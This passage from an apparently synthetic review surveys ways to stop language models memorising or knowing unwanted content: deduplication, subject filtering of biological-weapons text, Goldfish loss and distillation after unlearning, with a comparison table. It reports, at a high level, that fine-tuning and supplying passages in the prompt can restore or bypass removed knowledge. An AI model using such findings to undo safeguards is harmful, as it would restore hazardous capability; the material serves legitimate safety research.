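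In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) give the best recent evidence on what models still memorise when the number of copies is known. They started with an already deduplicated web collection and removed documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. They then inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

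Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training collection. A password that appears once is easier to extract from a model trained on a smaller collection, so reducing every text to one copy lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues recommend using more training data and putting sensitive texts near the beginning.

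A model can also learn a fact without memorising any particular wording, and *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that this happens very often. Deduplication meant to reduce recitation would do little to prevent it, especially if the fact appears in differently worded documents. Deduplication also does not remove harmful content that appears only once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues say that it is not enough for bank passwords or medical records, and that developers should never use such data for training.

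Some training methods can suppress recitation even of repeated texts. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation so that the models don't learn to predict every token in a passage. The paper reports no word-for-word memorisation, even of book passages that the models saw 128 times. But the variety of words in the models' continuations still rose with the number of exposures, so the repeated passages seem to have had some lasting effect on the models.

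None of these measures can repair an existing model. If a developer discovers after training that a model recites a phone number, cleaning the data helps only models trained on it afterward.

### Filtering out a subject before training

Data filtering deletes whole documents because of what they are about, including those that appear only once. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter works as follows:

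1. Use a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject.
2. Keep every training document that contains fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of documents pass.
3. Delete the rest, or have a small classifier decide which of them to keep.

The stricter version deleted all the flagged documents, and a milder one applied the classifier to data from the final phase of training. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. The classifier accounted for 0.83% of the training computation, which is a small addition for a developer who was going to train a model anyway.

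O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology. On questions about the filtered subject, the models did about as well as chance when each possible answer was scored separately. Ordinary multiple-choice questions are less reliable, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

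The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The original training, however, used about 1,800 times as many tokens as this attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

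Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. Training on deliberately false documents about the subject didn't help much and often made the filtered models better at the test questions.

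### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to make removal last longer. They began with an experiment that separates a model's behaviour from what its weights contain:

1. Train a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean.
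2. Train a second model of the same size on the English text only.
3. Continue training the first model until its outputs on both languages almost exactly match the second model's.
4. Train a student with random starting weights to match the same outputs.
5. Fine-tune all three models on Korean and compare how fast they learn.

The first model relearned Korean much faster than the second, although the two had behaved almost identically. The student learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. So even a near-perfect match with a retrained model's outputs doesn't prove that the unwanted content was removed.

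A developer normally has no such second model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues removed the ability with existing unlearning methods and used the treated model as the teacher. Again, the student was much slower to relearn the ability than its teacher. The researchers didn't try a pruned model as the teacher, but one might work if pruning had suppressed the content well. Any damage to the teacher would also carry over to the student. One of their teachers solved only 62% of the arithmetic problems it was supposed to keep solving, compared with 80% for another, and the weaker teacher's student gave poorer results.

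Starting from random weights costs almost as much as retraining. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, α controls how much of the old weights to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give a starting weight of 0.35. A higher α makes relearning slower but requires a longer repair.

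At its strongest, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. But that range is based on the number of training steps, and the teacher must also process the text in each step. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds about a third to the operations in each step and brings the total to about 80% to 107% of retraining. The more reliable advantage is that the developer doesn't have to find every document on the unwanted subject, since UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

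The results on a larger model were less impressive. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B, distilling on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used. Hazardous knowledge was slower to return, but the average MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. The researchers think longer distillation would help. The method makes most sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, because they can run the unlearning step first with little extra computation.

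### The options side by side

The durability results in the table come from different models, kinds of content and attacks, so they show only rough differences.

| Method | When it applies | Cost | Damage | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | After training, with examples of the content | Minutes per run with BalancedSubnet on a 7-billion-parameter model, plus a search for settings | Perplexity up 17% in Pythia 6.9B | Often weak: optimised inputs recovered most pictures from pruned image generators |
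| Fine-tuning | After training | From seconds to more than the original training, depending on the data | From an improvement to severe loss | Usually weak in language models, but one method withstood recovery in image generators |
| Retraining | After training, with the original data | A full training run | Loss of whatever only the deleted data taught | Complete for the deleted texts, but near-copies may remain |
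| Deduplication | Before training | Low, and it can shorten training | No rise in perplexity on new text | Prevents much recitation, but misses single copies and many near-copies |
| Data filtering | Before training, for a known subject | Less than 1% of training | None seen on unrelated tests | Withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but not information in the prompt |
| Distillation after unlearning | After training | 60–80% of the steps of retraining in the strongest version | MMLU 4.88% lower in a mild test on Gemma-2-2B | Close to retraining in small models |
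| Training that confines content to chosen weights | Before or during training | Close to a normal run | Some loss, mainly in related subjects | Close to filtering in small models |
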